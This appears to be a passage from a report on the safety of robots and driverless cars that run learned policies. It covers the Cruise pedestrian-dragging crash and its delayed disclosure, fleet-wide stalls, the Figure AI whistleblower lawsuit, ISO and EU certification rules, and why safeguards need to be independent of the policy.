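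In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. A human driver in the next lane hit the woman first, threw her into the Cruise car's path and fled. The table gives times relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
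| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The car commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 8.3 metres a second; the software classifies the crash as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
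| Within 5 | Remote assistants in Arizona connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a mode that slows the car to a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

According to Exponent, the car would have missed her completely if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane. Earlier, it had tracked her as she stopped in front of the other car and had predicted that their paths would cross, but the software did not account for a possible collision between them. Before that, it had accelerated toward the crosswalk while she was still in its lane, because its learned predictor had predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived.

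The pull-over made a serious collision worse. The car stood still for a twentieth of a second, too short for anyone to intervene. Its software had lost track of the pedestrian just before impact, partly because the car's body blocked the lidar's view of her. A side camera showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify them as part of a person.

A check on the wheels, which used no information about pedestrians, ended the dragging. It relied on a different physical signal from the one that had failed. Without this check, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres.

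Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the kind of calculation used to set a performance level would not have revealed this hazard. The design was wrong for a situation its developers had considered too unlikely to plan for. Cruise staff later called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an accident an "insane hypothetical".

Koopman recommends that after any collision a car should wait briefly for a remote assistant, and shouldn't move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone under the car. In this case ten seconds would probably have been enough. One of the remote assistants reported seeing the woman flung onto the hood. Koopman also argues that Cruise removed its human safety drivers too early, since a person in the car could have kept it from moving again.

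Robots whose fallback is a movement have the same weakness. The upper body of the simulated G1, for example, often hit something on the way to its preset posture. A robot's information about its surroundings is least reliable just after it has struck a person, so any movement after a collision needs separate evidence that the way is clear.

### What the first reports left out

By Cruise's count, this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in over five million miles. The count leaves out other injuries, such as a passenger's injury in an August 2023 collision between a Cruise car and a fire truck. One event in five million miles is compatible with a true rate of up to about one per million miles. If the cars averaged 12 miles an hour, the record covers about 420,000 hours. That is very large by the standards of robotics, but only a seventh of the failure-free hours needed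 to support level d.

The record is also only as accurate as the reports it is based on. Cruise had to report the crash to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within a day, and again after ten days. Neither report mentioned the dragging. Anyone compiling statistics from those two reports would have counted the crash as a success for the safeguard, because the car appeared to have braked and stopped after another driver caused an accident. The dragging appeared only in the 30-day report, when the company also recalled 950 cars.

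Quinn Emanuel describes how this happened in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Staff at those meetings played a full video, or tried to, but poor internet connections probably kept officials at three of the meetings from seeing it clearly, and nobody mentioned the dragging. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars, accusing the company of failing to disclose the manoeuvre.

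Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. Its clients were Cruise and General Motors, but Smith (2024) notes that its report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length and none of General Motors'. The report also leaves the question of the cars' safety to engineers. Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports present the most favourable picture possible. The damaging facts in them are therefore more trustworthy than the conclusions about motive.

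Cruise kept its fleet on the road for three weeks after the crash, and its chief executive called the event extremely rare. Rarity is a weaker reason to keep operating a fleet than a single machine, because every car with the same software would have made the same mistake in the same situation, whereas a fault such as a worn brake affects one car. Robots that run copies of one policy also share its faults, so a serious incident with one is a reason to stop the others until somebody understands the cause.

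### Cars that stop in the road

A car that stays stopped can also cause harm. Smart Cities Dive reports that complaints about stranded Cruise cars, some of which interfered with emergency vehicles, began almost as soon as the service opened in summer 2022. In August 2023 a line of them stopped in San Francisco's North Beach and clogged the streets. Koopman speculates that such criticism may have encouraged designers to make the cars pull over quickly after a collision.

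The problem continued after Cruise shut down. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at intersections and held up traffic. Waymo said its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. Each request was a sensible precaution on its own, but the fallback failed because the whole fleet relied on the same workers, and so many cars asked at once that the answers came late.

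Testing the stop function on one robot at a time would not reveal this problem. If two hundred humanoids in a warehouse all call a supervisor when the lights go out or the wireless network drops, they could cause a similar jam in the aisles and exits. The stop also has to suit the place, because a humanoid that halts on a staircase during a fire alarm has reached its minimum-risk condition but still obstructs people trying to leave.

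### The Figure AI lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He alleges that Figure fired him for warning executives that its humanoids could seriously injure people.

Mike Kalil's *'Skull-Cracking Force'* summarises the complaint, which alleges that Figure 02 produced forces more than twenty times the human pain threshold in impact tests, more than enough to fracture an adult's skull. A malfunctioning robot allegedly punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash about 6 millimetres deep and narrowly missing an employee. According to the complaint, Figure also ended work on certifying the emergency stop and removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.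 Employees allegedly stood near the robots without barriers, training or reliable stop controls.

Gruendel says he wrote a safety roadmap that Figure showed to investors, and that executives "gutted" it (Robotics & Automation News, 2025) after the funding round closed. Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025, citing a change in business direction. A few weeks earlier he had received a raise and a positive review.

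Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson said the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., no court had tried any of the claims as of early December 2026.

The alleged force is physically plausible. The complaint, as summarised, doesn't specify which pain threshold it uses, but the average for a blow to the forehead in Behrens and colleagues' tests was 117 newtons. Twenty times that is about 2,300 newtons. Under the standard's spring model, a robot hand with an effective mass of 3 kilograms would have to hit a free head at about 4.5 metres a second to produce that force, which is fast for a humanoid but possible. The calculation doesn't show that the tests happened as described. A force measured on a rigid test stand would also be higher than the force on a head, because a head moves away when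 hit.

Many factory robots can break bones, so safety depends more on whether software limits were active during the impact tests and on what would stop the robot when a person was in the way. The allegation about the emergency stop is therefore at least as important as the one about skulls. Even if it is true, it would need careful interpretation. Ding and colleagues could not justify a high rating for a humanoid's complete stop function, so a company might end such work because it was failing technically, but continuing to let people stand close to the robots would be harder to defend.

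The trial may never settle how dangerous the robots were. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's note on the case, explains that California law protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation. The law also presumes retaliation when a dismissal comes within 90 days of a complaint, unless the employer can rebut this. Gruendel could win without proving that the robots were unsafe, and Figure could win even if they were unsafe, by showing that it had other grounds for dismissing him. The impact data would be more informative than the verdict, but a settlement might leave them private.

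The DDG note also lists an allegation that Figure had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses. If that was true in 2025, the company could not now reconstruct a full safety record for that period, however many hours its robots had run. Public databases can't fill such a gap. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), records the lawsuit, which may involve several alleged events or none, so entries like this can't be used to calculate an injury rate.

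### Where certification stands in late 2026

A manufacturer can use the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 to assess an arm that runs a learned policy, because the standard's requirements apply to the safety functions around the policy. The standard contains no test of whether the policy itself will behave well.

It fits humanoids poorly, because they can't simply switch off. ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. It is still a draft, so no manufacturer can yet claim to conform to a finished version. Koetsier describes the rules for humanoids without fences as nowhere near ready. Koetsier's article relies heavily on an executive at iMerit, which sells data services to AI developers and benefits from the argument that robots need more data, but the unfinished standard supports the judgement. The finished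 standard will cover industrial sites, not homes.

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess the conformity of most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. If a machine has such a system built in, the independent body must assess only that system.

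The rule depends on what the network is for. A policy that folds laundry doesn't ensure a safety function, so it falls outside this category even if it is the most dangerous part of the robot. A network that detects people and triggers a protective stop falls inside it if the network counts as self-evolving. That is less clear when the developer trains the network once and then freezes it, as with nearly all the policies and monitors described here. A frozen network doesn't evolve in use, but its behaviour came from learning, and its maker can't explain that behaviour by reading the code. The more cautious reading includes frozen networks, because the reasons for an outside assessment apply just as much to them.

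The regulation also requires machines with self-evolving control to stay within a defined task and space. Software that ensures a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep those data for a year. The data are meant to show national authorities that the machine conforms. They could also help investigators after an accident, but they won't give the public injury rates.

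### What a certificate attests

A certificate means that an assessor examined a particular version of a product and found that it met particular requirements. For an emergency stop, the requirements might include level d for everything from the button to the contactors. This scope is usually printed on the certificate but is easy to overlook in an advertisement. Certification of a robot's battery, scanner and stop button does not cover the robot as a whole.

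The certificate does not cover the installation either. The company that installs the robot has to check the scanner's position and the separation distance more than once, because the distance depends on how the robot moves.

Learned policies make this harder, since developers may replace them every few weeks. Suppose a new walking policy makes a humanoid more agile but lengthens its worst stopping time from 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. In the extra half second, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers another 80 centimetres, and the robot also moves further. The scanner still works as certified, but the robot now stops too late. One remedy is to have the safety controller enforce the assumptions, for example by measuring the robot's speed and intervening when it exceeds the value used to calculate the distance. Another is to repeat the stopping tests after every update, which takes time but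 is much easier than testing everything the new policy might do.

A certificate also can't show that the limits suit the people nearby, who may include children. Certification proves less than its reputation suggests, but it is still valuable because it gives outsiders a reason to believe that a simple function will work when needed, without trusting the company's videos or its account of its own incidents.

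### Why a safeguard should be independent

The Cruise car stopped dragging the pedestrian because of a check on its wheels that didn't depend on the perception software, which had lost track of her. Independence of this kind makes accidents less likely. For example, if a policy gives a dangerous command once in 100 hours, and a safeguard that fails independently of the policy misses one in 1,000 of those commands, a dangerous command gets through about once in 100,000 hours.

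If 2% of the dangerous cases come from a fault that always makes both the policy and the safeguard fail, such as a frozen camera image, the safeguard misses about 2.1% of dangerous commands instead of 0.1%, and one gets through about every 4,800 hours. Making the safeguard ten times more reliable in the other cases would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining failures come from the shared fault.

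Several of the safeguards in earlier sections share a computer or camera images with the policies they protect against, so both can fail together. A failure detector that reads a policy's internal values needs the policy's computer to be running. A guardrail model that uses the same camera images can miss a hand that the policy also missed. A safety filter on the robot's main processor stops when that processor crashes, and its protection is lost unless a separate controller detects the loss of signal and responds. These safeguards are still useful because they can catch mistakes that a simple device can't recognise. But a designer can't multiply their failure rates together as if the failures were independent.

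Running the policy and its safeguards on the same computer is also a security risk. Someone who gains control of a robot's main computer can change the policy, and can also change the speed and force limits if they are settings on that computer. The last safeguard should generally be on separate hardware, with its own sensors and limits that nobody can change over the network used to update the policy. The main computer may signal the safety controller to stop the robot but shouldn't be able to cancel a stop. If the connection between them fails, the robot should default to a safe state.

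Cybersecurity came up less often than physical safety in the studies that Sárosi reviewed. The new EU regulation does require manufacturers to protect safety-related software against both accidental and deliberate corruption.

A safety device that is separate from the policy has to be simple enough to assess, which usually means that it has less information. The wheel check on the Cruise car could detect only that the car wasn't moving as commanded, and it took four seconds from the start of the pull-over to react. A laser scanner can detect that something is two metres away but not that the robot is about to hand someone a knife blade first. On a humanoid, the separation can't be complete, because staying upright takes the same joints, motors and battery that the policy uses.
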